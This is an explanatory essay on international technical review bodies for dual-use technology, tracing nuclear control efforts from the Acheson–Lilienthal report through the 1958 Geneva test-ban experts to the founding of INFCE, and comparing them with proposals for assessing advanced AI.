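# International technical reviews of dual-use technology, from the nuclear fuel cycle to AI

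## What a technical review body does, and the terms of dual-use control

A dual-use technology serves civilian purposes and can also cause harm on a large scale. Nuclear power is the standard example, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can, with some rearrangement, make the core of a bomb. Chemistry, microbiology and the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems raise the same difficulty. Governments that disagree about such a technology sometimes study it together before they negotiate over it. They give the work to a technical review body, an international group that assesses the technology and reports back but cannot make or enforce rules. The fullest precedent is the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE) of 1977 to 1980, which was open to states outside the main non-proliferation treaty and did not bind participants to its results.

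Governments start with a study because they do not trust each other's evidence. They know that states that already have the technology gain from controls that keep others out, which makes those states' warnings sound self-serving, and that states that want the technology gain from playing down its dangers.

Even a standing inspectorate can face political disputes over its work. In November 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not use it to make weapons, reported that it could not rule out a diversion of nuclear material in Iran. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, Iran has accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and military action did follow IAEA findings twice in 18 months. Washington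 had also offered $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work, which Tehran said could turn inspectors into spies.

### Assessing, testing, inspecting and negotiating

Assessing means weighing existing evidence and reporting on it. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI does this, and its 40 researchers released their first assessment on 1 July 2026 (Finlay 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*). Testing produces new evidence. Many countries have set up AI safety institutes to measure the risks of advanced models (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). A tester at such an institute might give a model software with known flaws and count how many it finds.

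Inspection is narrower, since an inspector checks whether one party is keeping to conditions it has accepted. Associated Press reporter Stephanie Liechtenstein (2026) wrote in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* that IAEA inspectors were at the Bushehr power plant from 12 to 15 September 2026, and that it was the only Iranian site they had inspected since the war of June 2025. Negotiators trade concessions. In the 2015 nuclear deal, for example, Iran accepted limits on its programme and extensive monitoring, and six powers agreed to lift sanctions in return. The United States left the deal in 2018.

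An assessment requires a government to provide experts and some documents. A test requires access to the technology itself, an inspection requires entry to the country's territory, and a negotiation requires concessions. A government can therefore join an assessment while refusing the other three, which is why rivals will take part in the same review body when they will not meet anywhere else.

The separation is never complete, though. Governments know that whatever is in a review will be used in the next negotiation. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), representatives of 195 states approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

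### Four choices in the mandate

A review body's mandate is the text that sets what the body may study, who takes part, how it decides and what its results oblige anyone to do. Four choices in the mandate matter most here.

The first step in a review is choosing its scope, which is already a political decision. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) describes the dilemma for AI. A review confined to the risks of advanced systems frustrates states that worry more about missing the benefits, including poor countries but also China and France. A broader review is slower and creates more to disagree about, and countries such as Britain and the United States may complain that it dilutes the discussion of risk. Nuclear buyers had an equivalent worry about supply assurance, meaning a credible promise that suppliers will not cut off a customer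 who keeps the agreed conditions, so a study of weapons risk alone would have offered them little.

Open participation means admitting states that do not belong to the treaty, alliance or organisation behind the review. These are often the states whose conduct worries the others, so a study limited to members may persuade only those who already agree with it. Admitting them makes the review slower and weakens its common purpose to some extent.

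A mandate may also make access to a civilian technology conditional on safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspection used to detect its diversion. For AI, the term refers to proposed controls with the same purpose. Suppliers then share fuel, equipment or know-how with states that accept the controls and withhold it from those that refuse. Linking access to safeguards changes the politics of a review considerably, because a finding that a technology is too dangerous to share becomes a reason to deny it to one of the review's participants.

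The last choice is whether the results are binding. Participants in a non-binding review have no obligations afterwards, so they can speak more frankly, but they can also easily ignore the report. A binding commitment is an obligation under treaty or law, even if nobody can enforce it. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, binds its members but has no formal inspections and relies on what they choose to disclose. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union, while a member, ran a secret weapons programme until defectors revealed it.

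### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Research on environmental policy has found that governments listen to an assessment when they judge it salient, credible and legitimate. *Information as Influence*, by Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, named these three judgements, and *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, by Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), defined them. An assessment is salient if it is relevant to a choice the user is facing at the time. It is credible if the user considers it technically adequate; most officials cannot check the science, so they go by who took part and how. It is legitimate if the user believes the process was fair and took account of the user's interests.

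Salience, credibility and legitimacy are all perceptions, so one government may accept a report that another rejects. Strength in two of them does not make up for failure in the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995 ran to over 1,000 pages and drew on more than 1,500 scientists, according to *From science to policy* (Cash and Clark, 2001). The treaty delegates it was written for largely ignored it because it dealt with questions that interested them little. The early IPCC had a different problem, as participants from developing countries began to ask why so few of their scientists were there.

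The standards also conflict. If the designers of a review keep officials away from the scientists to protect its credibility, the officials have no hand in choosing the questions, and the answers may be useless to them. If the designers let the officials in, salience improves, but a sceptical reader can say that politics shaped the science. Inviting more countries helps legitimacy, but each new participant may want to reframe the subject, until the original audience no longer recognises its own problem. Pouget and colleagues found the same conflicts in AI and concluded that no single body could satisfy all the demands. They proposed both a broad UN process with governments deeply involved and a faster annual report on advanced AI, written mainly by independent scientists. That seems sensible, although governments could then quote whichever report suits them.

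The case studies of Cash and colleagues concern water management, farm research, El Niño forecasts and fisheries. None involves rivals who fear each other's weapons, a setting in which legitimacy probably matters more. Cash and colleagues also argue that thresholds exist but do not say where they lie, so the framework is better at explaining failures than at predicting them. *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, based on over seventy interviews with policy-makers in urban water, challenges the framework directly. It treats the three standards as largely the scientists' own view and proposes applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility instead. The two lists overlap, though, because Cash and colleagues already count timing as part of salience.

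### Nuclear terms

About 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors. Nearly all the rest are the heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Iran's reactor at Bushehr runs on fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent. A bomb needs about 90 per cent, and before the strikes of June 2025 Iran held roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

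Uranium enriched to 60 per cent is much more than two-thirds of the way to 90 per cent. If a plant starts with 1,000 uranium atoms, 7 of them light, and loses none of the light ones, it must remove about 844 heavy atoms to reach 4.5 per cent. Going on to 60 per cent means removing another 144, and going from there to 90 per cent means removing about 4 more. Most of the work goes into making ordinary reactor fuel, which is why people worry about civilian enrichment plants.

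The other route to a bomb uses plutonium. Inside a working reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which makes up roughly one per cent of the spent fuel. Spent fuel is so radioactive that it is hard to steal or handle. Reprocessing removes that protection by dissolving the fuel in acid and chemically separating the plutonium, a few kilograms of which are enough for a weapon. Breeder reactors make more plutonium than they burn, which strongly appealed to energy planners who expected uranium to run short. But a country that relies on breeders must reprocess routinely and move plutonium about as an ordinary fuel. The political scientist Christopher Way told the workshop recorded in the National Research Council's *Proliferation Risk in Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2011) that before 1970, states seeking weapons favoured the plutonium route.

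Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more states or groups. Proliferation resistance means the features of a technology and its institutions that make misuse harder, slower, costlier or easier to detect. Resistance is a matter of degree. The nuclear engineer William Charlton told the same workshop that probably no fuel cycle is proliferation-proof, and that the question for a determined state is how much time it needs.

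The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, rests on a bargain. The five states that tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them for the time being and promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member state gives up nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. In return, these states have a right to peaceful nuclear technology and to take part in exchanging it.

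The treaty sets no limit on enrichment or reprocessing for peaceful purposes, and it lets a member withdraw on three months' notice. A state can therefore lawfully build up its capacity for both and leave later. Iran is still a member, but La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 the country's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, called on the authorities to consider leaving.

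Safeguards work much like an audit. A state declares what nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, compare the results with the state's records, and leave seals and cameras so they can account for it between visits. Once that monitoring is interrupted, the earlier figures become less reliable. The IAEA can still put Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms, but it cannot say where the material is or what condition it is in.

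The agency also cannot punish anyone. Its staff report to a board of 35 member states, 13 of which have seats because of their advanced nuclear technology. The board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, the only body that can impose UN sanctions or authorise force. The board referred Iran in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years.

### AI terms

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers set through training. They start with random values, have the model predict the next piece of a text, and adjust the weights slightly to improve its predictions. They repeat this over an enormous body of writing and then train the model further on particular tasks. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, the processing power that specialised chips in large data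 centres supply. Running a copy of the finished model takes far less.

The finished weights are a computer file. Some developers keep the file on their own machines and let customers use the model remotely. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the file and run it, and the developer can no longer monitor what users do or withdraw the model. Users can also retrain the model to remove the refusals the developer built in.

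Biological and cyber misuse come up most often in security discussions. Advice that helps a student work out why a cell culture keeps dying could also help someone grow a pathogen. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software could help the bank fix them or a thief exploit them, depending on who uses it first. In both cases, the harmful request can look almost exactly like the useful one.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

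*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The comparison in these works rests on a few similarities: both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and dangerous uses, matter to the balance of power, and might do harm on a global scale.

The comparison between nuclear technology and AI is weakest on material accounting, which is where nuclear safeguards are strongest. If ten kilograms of nuclear material leave a store, an inspector can find the loss by weighing what remains and checking it against the records. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal that a copy had been made.

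This explains the interest in chips. Sastry and colleagues, whose 2024 work Hatz discusses, argue that governments could control computing hardware somewhat as they control uranium, because it is tangible and comes from a concentrated supply chain. They also concede that chips emit no radiation that would reveal them, and that released model weights have no real nuclear parallel. Baker, another writer in the review, argues that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than the nuclear verification that has already succeeded, provided that inspectors focus on hardware and governments prepare the methods in advance. His argument is reasonable for the training of new models but much weaker for weights that have already leaked.

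Hatz concludes that the analogy is useful even where the likeness fails, because it supplies a vocabulary, offers warnings from plans that went wrong, and makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. This is persuasive up to a point. But while her 43 works show how people use the comparison, they are poor evidence of how many experts accept it. She searched for English-language works that drew recommendations from a nuclear case, and a writer who thought nuclear history had nothing to teach would seldom have written one.

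Most of the objections in the review concern inspection, so they do not apply to a body that only assesses and has nothing to count. Such a body still faces other differences between nuclear technology and AI. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, whereas private companies lead in AI, and much of the newest evidence is their commercial property. AI has had no shared shock like Hiroshima to settle whether the danger is real. AI also changes quickly. An IPCC report typically takes five to seven years, and if a report on AI took that long, the models it described would be long out of use.

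## Expert reviews of nuclear technology, 1946 to 1976

### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

The first detailed American plan for controlling nuclear technology took under eight weeks to write. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, expected the new United Nations to set up a commission on atomic energy, and he wanted the American delegate to be prepared. He appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which passed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of a large public power company, chaired the group. The other four were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell Telephone. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), is usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

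The consultants studied the technical facts before they considered what to recommend. They toured Los Alamos and the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, questioned scientists, engineers and geologists, and had unlimited access to the government's secrets. They expected only to list some options with the strengths and limits of each, but after a month the five men, who had started with very different views, agreed on the essentials of a plan. They thought others would agree too if they went through the same process. Other Americans with the same access might well have done so, but the Soviet Union had not taken part and could not see the secret files. Acheson's committee estimated that revealing even the facts needed to discuss the plan might save a capable country a year on a five-year bomb programme.

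Barnard and colleagues set out to design a system of inspection but concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail. Civilian and military work share most of the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge what a plant's owner intended. Guarding a single enrichment plant like the one at Oak Ridge would take an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want the job, and an agency that did no research of its own would soon fail to recognise new ways of cheating. Barnard and colleagues proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Anyone else who opened a mine would then be breaking the rules, regardless of its stated purpose.

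States and companies would keep the "safe" activities. The consultants counted power reactors among these only because they believed in "denaturing", which means mixing a bomb material with another isotope of the same element to make it unusable in weapons but still usable as fuel. Uranium-235, for example, can be diluted with uranium-238. The two isotopes behave alike in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemical methods cannot separate them. The consultants estimated that a state that seized a power reactor's denatured fuel would need two or three years to make a few bombs from it. They also warned that new methods might one day make denatured material explosive.

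The State Department published the report on 28 March, and public discussion soon focused on denaturing. Readers could not check the report's claim about it, because the supporting facts were secret. On 9 April the State Department (1946) released a statement by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer and another of the original five. They wrote that denaturing would help but could not provide adequate safety by itself. Building a plant to separate out the denaturant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. If a state might already have such a plant, it would be unwise to count on even a year's delay. With some materials, the denaturant would only weaken the bomb.

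The twelve scientists withdrew very little, since the report had made denaturing only one part of a larger system. But in less than two weeks, a hedged technical judgement had become a popular belief that the scientists had to correct. In *Proliferation Resistance*, Pilat (2009) traces the hope placed in denaturing from 1946 into the fuel cycle studies of the 1970s and beyond, and finds that it has had little practical consequence. His main objection is that most states could process the material to remove the barrier, though he thinks such barriers could do more against terrorists.

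The larger plan failed for political reasons. The United States presented a version of it, the Baruch Plan, to the UN commission in 1946. According to *A history of non-proliferation efforts*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the United States meant to keep its bombs until international control was complete, while the Soviet Union wanted all bombs abolished first. Neither side compromised, and Congress passed a law requiring secrecy. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

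### The Geneva Conference of Experts, 1958

In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union were considering a ban on nuclear tests, which neither would sign without a way to detect violations. They tried to establish the facts together at a conference of experts, which they arranged by exchanging notes between April and June, according to their covering letters in the United Nations' *Rapport de la Conférence d'experts* (1958). Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. The United States, Britain, France and Canada formed a single team, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania each sent a delegation. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for American intelligence readers, Scoville wrote that the three smaller Eastern delegations contributed nothing of substance and read out papers that the Soviets had apparently prepared.

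The experts at the conference had to determine whether violations of a test ban could be detected, and with what equipment. The Soviets spent the first two days pressing the West to promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. The Western team insisted on a purely technical agenda. The Soviets asked for a day's delay, presumably to get instructions, and then gave way.

A nuclear explosion can produce a pressure wave in air or water, radioactive debris, a tremor in the ground and a pulse of radio waves. When a test takes place in the air, one of these signs can confirm another. A meteor can produce a similar pressure wave and lightning a similar radio pulse, but neither leaves fresh radioactive debris. When a bomb explodes deep underground, the debris stays buried and only the tremor can be detected from a distance.

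The next problem is to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in all directions, so the first movement at every station is away from the source. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, which pushes the ground towards some stations and pulls it away from others. A clear first movement towards the source at any station therefore rules out an explosion. The experts wanted at least five stations around any tremor to get a signal strong enough to show this first movement.

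That requirement largely determined the size of the network. The Western team's first design, meant to work for explosions as small as one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT), needed about 650 stations. The Soviets proposed 100, far too few to meet the five-station rule, and suggested also using existing seismic stations. The Western team objected that a host country could easily falsify those stations' records. The Western team then proposed raising the threshold to five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. At that level the Western design needed 160 to 170 stations and the Soviet one 130. The Soviets accepted the Western figure shortly before the talks ended, so the five-kiloton threshold was partly a compromise over the number of stations.

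The agreed network would have 160 to 170 control posts on land, 60 of them on islands, and about ten ships. Each post would need about 30 specialists, and 15 to 20 posts would stand on Soviet soil. The experts expected the network to be good at detecting explosions of one kiloton or more in the air and under water. They also expected it to identify at least 90 per cent of the earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton underground test, leaving 20 to 100 a year unexplained. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the unexplained events and might have to drill many hundreds of feet to find proof. The experts made no recommendation for detecting explosions above 30 to 50 kilometres, because neither side showed any experience of doing so.

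Each side's science tended to suit its politics. The Soviets, who wanted few foreigners in their country, relied on simplified theory that made detection look easy. The Soviet Nobel laureate Semenov amused the Western scientists by saying that some experimental evidence must be faulty because it conflicted with his theories. But evidence changed minds. When the Soviets claimed that pressure waves could be detected at very long ranges, three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations of real tests and showed that the ranges were much shorter. The Soviets adopted the Western text with minor changes. They later accepted flights to collect debris over their own territory, in Soviet aircraft with foreign observers, and agreed to the principle of inspection.

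Scoville concluded that the Soviets would give way whenever the West held to a sound technical position. He was judging his own side's performance, which makes this conclusion somewhat less reliable. His account of Soviet intentions is more convincing because it contradicted what many of the Americans had suspected when they arrived, which was that Moscow planned to test in secret while a ban held the West back. The Soviets pressed for a network sensitive to one kiloton, which would have made secret testing harder, and the Western delegates he spoke to changed their minds.

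The conference left open who would run the network. Villard reported in *Telegram Denuc 163 From Geneva* that in mid-August the Soviet chairman asked the West to recognise the need for "parity" in the governing body and said no such body could exist until the two sides settled the point. The Western team refused to discuss it. Keeping politics off the agenda made agreement possible, but the question of control was bound to come up again as soon as diplomats took over.

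In his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* of 22 August 1958, Eisenhower welcomed the finding that effective supervision of a test ban was technically possible, and he proposed negotiations. In the United Nations' *Question of Disarmament* (1958), the Secretary-General recommended the same technical approach for other disarmament problems.

### How the agreed findings came apart

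Negotiations opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958. The experts had relied heavily on a single American test, Rainier, of September 1957, for their conclusions about underground explosions. The United States had just finished a series of tests, Hardtack II, that gave its seismologists new underground data, and a first analysis indicated that those conclusions needed substantial revision. A panel of seismologists examined the data. On 5 January 1959, less than five months after the experts had agreed on their conclusions, the President's science advisers published a statement based on the panel's findings.

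If a bomb goes off in a big enough underground cavity, or "large hole", its pressure spreads over the walls, and the rock flexes instead of shattering. Much less of the energy leaves as a tremor, which physicists call decoupling. In September 1959 a secret Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group concluded that a large hole might hide explosions from the Geneva network altogether, unless future tests contradicted the theory. Nobody knew whether such a hole was practical or what it would cost, and the group thought it would take at least a year to find out, perhaps several. It wanted complete plans for a nuclear test in a cavity, an awkward request because the governments were negotiating an end to testing.

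Scoville was a member of this group. The year before, he had judged the network adequate to deter secret tests above one kiloton, provided inspectors could visit suspicious sites. Now he and his colleagues found it very difficult to estimate what the network could do below about 20 kilotons, even without large holes. Their figures for earthquakes in the Soviet Union, which assumed better equipment and tremors as strong as Rainier's, show where the trouble lay:

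| Strength of earthquake, as an explosion (kilotons) | Number a year | Detected | Identified as earthquakes | Detected but not identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 1,200 | 750 | 5 | 745 |
| 1 to 2 | 675 | 670 | 30 | 640 |
| 2 to 5 | 385 | 385 | 85 | 300 |
| Above 5 | 290 | 290 | 260 | 30 |

The network would register almost every tremor above one kiloton. It would identify fewer than a quarter of those between two and five kilotons, leaving 300 a year, any of which might be a test. It would identify about 90 per cent of those above five kilotons. This last figure was close to what the experts had promised in 1958, but it now depended on improvements to the equipment.

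The 1959 findings did not change the experts' conclusions about explosions in the lower atmosphere, where they had hundreds of observations. The experts made their mistakes where they had extrapolated from very little data, and their unanimous report made it easy to overlook which conclusions were well supported and which were not. Eisenhower's statement treated supervision as a single problem that science had solved. The agreement between rivals was also weaker evidence than it looked, because two governments can accept a threshold that is inaccurate.

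Revising the figures was harder than agreeing on them. The Soviets had accepted control posts and the principle of inspection based on the August findings. The Americans now said, citing their own tests, that the same network would detect less, which implied more inspections on Soviet soil. A Soviet official could reasonably suspect that the terms were changing. The experts had gone home, and the two sides had not arranged in advance to judge new evidence together.

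Seismology was one obstacle to agreement, but by February 1959 the talks had also stalled over who would staff the control posts, according to the press report *Deadlock at Geneva*. The Soviets said they could not trust international personnel, who might damage Russia's reputation or cover up for the West. The conference ended in January 1962, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The period of the conference on the discontinuance of Nuclear Weapon tests* (1970). In 1963 the three powers banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. A ban on underground tests had to wait for later seismic work and a 1996 treaty.

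### Why buyers stopped trusting suppliers

Civilian nuclear technology had meanwhile become an export business. In 1953 Eisenhower offered American help to countries that wanted nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and other suppliers followed. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history that draws on newly opened British archives, describes one of the first big transfers, a Canadian research reactor for India. Canada supplied the reactor without safeguards, partly because the two countries made the deal before the IAEA existed.

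On 18 May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, using material from an unsafeguarded reactor. India had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so it had not broken the treaty. This worried nuclear suppliers because it meant that a buyer could use civilian trade to build a bomb without violating the NPT.

The suppliers were also selling more sensitive equipment than before. In 1975 West Germany agreed to provide Brazil with eight reactors, as well as plants for enrichment and reprocessing. France contracted to build reprocessing plants in South Korea and Pakistan. These plants would bring the countries that owned them close to having usable bomb material. SIPRI notes that safeguards and other conditions had become part of the competition for contracts.

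US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger responded by bringing the suppliers together. The United States invited Britain, the Soviet Union, West Germany, France, Canada and Japan, and kept the group small to make agreement more likely. The group began meeting secretly in London in 1975 and later grew to 15 states. Its members considered inviting Australia, a potential uranium exporter, but feared they would then have to invite South Africa, Niger and Gabon. In November 1975 they also discussed admitting customer countries, possibly including India and Pakistan, but made no decision.

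By the end of 1975 the suppliers had agreed on most of a common set of guidelines. A buyer's government had to promise not to use imports for explosives and to physically protect the material. It also needed the supplier's consent to enrich uranium above 20 per cent in a plant it had bought. Suppliers would show "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The American, British and Canadian governments also wanted buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those they had built themselves. France refused, since it had not joined the NPT and regarded any link between exports and the treaty as discriminatory.

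The United States was also tightening its export conditions. Until about 1975 it had considered safeguards on sensitive plants sufficient protection, but now it opposed the sale of such plants altogether. It pressed France and West Germany to cancel their contracts, and when they resisted, it pressed the buyers. South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on American protection, gave up their plans, while Brazil and Pakistan refused. Congress threatened to cut off aid to countries that bought or sold such plants and considered export rules that would also apply to existing agreements. Even Japan, which had advanced IAEA safeguards, needed American permission to reprocess American-supplied fuel at its Tokai Mura plant. Older agreements gave the United States no such control over Europe.

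The buyers complained that the suppliers were rewriting the NPT bargain without them. The London guidelines added limits on enrichment and reprocessing that the treaty did not contain, and at France's request they covered both NPT members and non-members. A country that had signed the treaty and opened all its plants to inspectors therefore faced the same "restraint" as one that had done neither. The guidelines also applied only to states without nuclear weapons, and one of Britain's stated aims in the talks was to protect its status as a nuclear-weapon state. I think any buyer would have seen this as a change in the terms, although the suppliers had good reason to worry about what they were selling.

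Secrecy made suspicions of the Nuclear Suppliers Group worse. After leaks to the press, some members worried about looking like a cartel, and the group published its guidelines only in 1978. The American magazine Resources, reviewing the events of 1977, reported that European competitors suspected Washington of protecting its dominance in reactor sales. Energy-poor countries felt that only a nation with America's uranium and fossil fuel could put preventing proliferation ahead of energy supply. Rumours that Washington might cut off enriched uranium strengthened both impressions and gave buyers a reason to want their own enrichment and reprocessing plants, which the United States was trying to prevent.

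### Carter's proposal of April 1977

On 7 April 1977 President Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would indefinitely defer commercial reprocessing and the use of recycled plutonium at home. It would also delay its commercial breeder reactors and expand its enrichment capacity, so that other countries could buy fuel and have less need to reprocess their own. He asked other governments to follow. France, West Germany, Japan and Britain, which were planning to use plutonium commercially, objected strongly. Critics pointed out that the United States was behind Western Europe in breeder technology and had plenty of uranium, so it was giving up less than it asked others to.

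In the same announcement, Carter called for INFCE, which would study the proliferation dangers of each part of the fuel cycle and look for safer alternatives. This time buyers would take part alongside suppliers. According to SIPRI, the US government hoped this would lead to rules that were stricter than the treaty's and acceptable to more countries. Unlike Lilienthal's consultants, who had studied the facts before choosing a policy, Carter had already chosen his, and the governments he invited knew which answer he wanted.

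## Mandate and membership of the nuclear fuel cycle evaluation, 1977 to 1980

When Carter proposed INFCE in April 1977, he spoke of guaranteeing fuel and spent-fuel storage to "nations sharing common non-proliferation objectives". Six months later, 40 countries set up the study on terms that a government could accept even if it did not share US objectives or belong to the NPT.

American officials spent the intervening months recruiting. The leaders of the main Western economies accepted the idea "in principle" at their London summit on 7 and 8 May. Around the start of August, Joseph Nye, the U.S. State Department official in charge of non-proliferation, visited New Delhi. According to the department's *Telegram From the Consulate General in Bombay to the Department of State*, he told Indian officials that the evaluation was central to Washington's aims. They said they were inclined in principle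 to take part and asked detailed questions about how the work would be organised.

Forty countries and four international organisations attended the founding conference in Washington from 19 to 21 October 1977, according to the IAEA's *INFCE summary volume* (1980). The conference ended with a communiqué that became INFCE's mandate. The United States sent the text to the UN six days later in a three-page note (United Nations, *Note verbale dated 27 October 1977*, 1977).

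### The Washington communiqué

The participants began by declaring an "urgent need" to meet the world's energy requirements and agreed that nuclear energy for peaceful purposes should be "widely available". This suited countries buying reactors and companies selling them, because a study with that starting point was unlikely to advise against nuclear power. The European Commission's *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE)* (1980), a report to the European Community's governments, notes that the terms of reference left out any comparison with other energy sources and any thorough study of the effects on health and the environment.

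The participants then said that governments could and should act, through national measures and international agreements, to minimise the danger of proliferation "without jeopardizing energy supplies" or the development of peaceful nuclear energy. The United States benefited because governments that planned to use plutonium commercially now agreed that the danger called for action, and because the mention of national measures left room for American export laws. The reference to energy supplies helped those other governments resist a ban on reprocessing, since they could argue that it threatened their energy supply.

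The participants did not say which of the two aims should prevail if they conflicted. A reprocessing plant in Japan, for example, would let the country get more energy from its imported uranium but would also separate plutonium. The communiqué could be cited to support either an American objection to the plant or a Japanese defence of it. This ambiguity allowed both governments to sign, but it left the experts without a standard for weighing the two aims.

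Developing countries obtained a clause saying their specific needs and conditions deserved "special consideration". The clause put those needs on the agenda but promised no fuel, money or equipment. On 3 November Nye explained the evaluation to 19 UN delegations, most of them from developing countries. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations* lists their questions, most of which came from Argentina, Brazil, Pakistan and Yugoslavia. Delegates asked why the suppliers' group in London was still closed to recipients and what would happen to it during the evaluation. They asked whether developing countries were supposed to postpone programmes based on existing technology until INFCE finished, and how long the new technology would take to prove. They also asked whether the United States would consider stopping its own weapons research or was only asking others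 to accept stricter safeguards.

The participants agreed that INFCE would be "a technical and analytical study" and not a negotiation. France, which had refused to link its exports to the NPT, could therefore send experts without reopening that argument, and so could India. This also meant that the experts could describe options but not recommend one. Nye seems to have had a more ambitious goal for the study. He told the UN delegations that a major American objective at INFCE was to develop new proliferation-resistant and economical technologies.

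Governments would receive the evaluation's results but "would not be committed" to them. This protected both sides of the dispute over plutonium. Even if the experts criticized their policies, West Germany would not have to cancel its sale to Brazil and the United States would not have to relax its export controls. But the participants also agreed that governments would consider the results in later international discussions of nuclear cooperation, controls and safeguards. The experts therefore had a reason to argue over the wording of the reports, even though it was not binding, because everyone knew it would come up again in bargaining.

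The clause on fuel choices gave countries with plutonium programmes their strongest protection. The participants promised "mutual respect for each country's choices and decisions" and said that the work would not jeopardise anyone's fuel cycle policies, agreements or contracts, "provided that agreed safeguards measures are applied". This proviso required little of countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty had agreed to safeguards on all their nuclear material, whereas India, which had not joined, had agreed to them only at particular plants. Both could say that they were applying the safeguards they had agreed to.

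The promise to respect existing agreements did not restrain Washington much. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which Carter signed in March 1978, required the administration to renegotiate its nuclear cooperation agreements. By the end of that year it had opened negotiations or preliminary discussions with 16 countries, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *First Annual Report on Nuclear Non-Proliferation* (1979). While INFCE was under way, the administration also decided case by case whether customers could send American-supplied fuel abroad for reprocessing. The usual test was physical need, such as a full storage pool. If a country failed this test, the administration could still approve a transfer under a contract older than Carter's policy, provided that the transfer served American non-proliferation aims and the country was "actively cooperating" in the search for safer ways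 to deal with spent fuel. Taking part in INFCE was an obvious way to cooperate. Two Japanese utilities had requests of this kind before the department in 1978, and for a country in Japan's position, participation was probably less voluntary than the communiqué implied.

### Groups, chairs and secretariat

The Washington conference divided the fuel cycle among eight working groups. Countries volunteered to chair them, according to *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation* by Skjoldebrand, the IAEA official who coordinated the agency's technical contributions.

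| Group | Subject | Co-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Availability of nuclear fuel and heavy water (a coolant and moderator for some reactors) | Canada, Egypt, India |
| 2 | Availability of enrichment | France, West Germany, Iran |
| 3 | Assurances of long-term supply | Australia, Philippines, Switzerland |
| 4 | Reprocessing and the handling and reuse of plutonium | Japan, United Kingdom |
| 5 | Fast breeder reactors | Belgium, Italy, Soviet Union |
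| 6 | Management of spent fuel | Argentina, Spain |
| 7 | Management and disposal of waste | Finland, Netherlands, Sweden |
| 8 | Advanced fuel cycles and reactors | South Korea, Romania, United States |

Countries that volunteer to chair a group tend to know its subject and have a stake in it. Japan and Britain, which had objected to Carter's policy, chaired the group on reprocessing. The United States chaired the group on advanced alternatives, where it hoped to find substitutes for plutonium. It had no chair in the groups on reprocessing and breeders, where its case was most likely to meet resistance, but it could still submit papers to them because every participant could contribute to every group on an equal footing. In September 1978, for instance, the United States presented a paper in Vienna on the proliferation risks of different fuel cycles to both the breeder group and the advanced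 alternatives group.

Some of the pairings were also awkward. Canada had supplied India with a research reactor and had particular reason to regret it after India's nuclear explosion of 1974, yet the two countries co-chaired the fuel group with Egypt. Developing countries held a substantial share of the 22 chairs, with one each for Egypt, India, Iran, the Philippines, Argentina and South Korea, but none of these six chairs was in the groups on reprocessing, breeders or waste.

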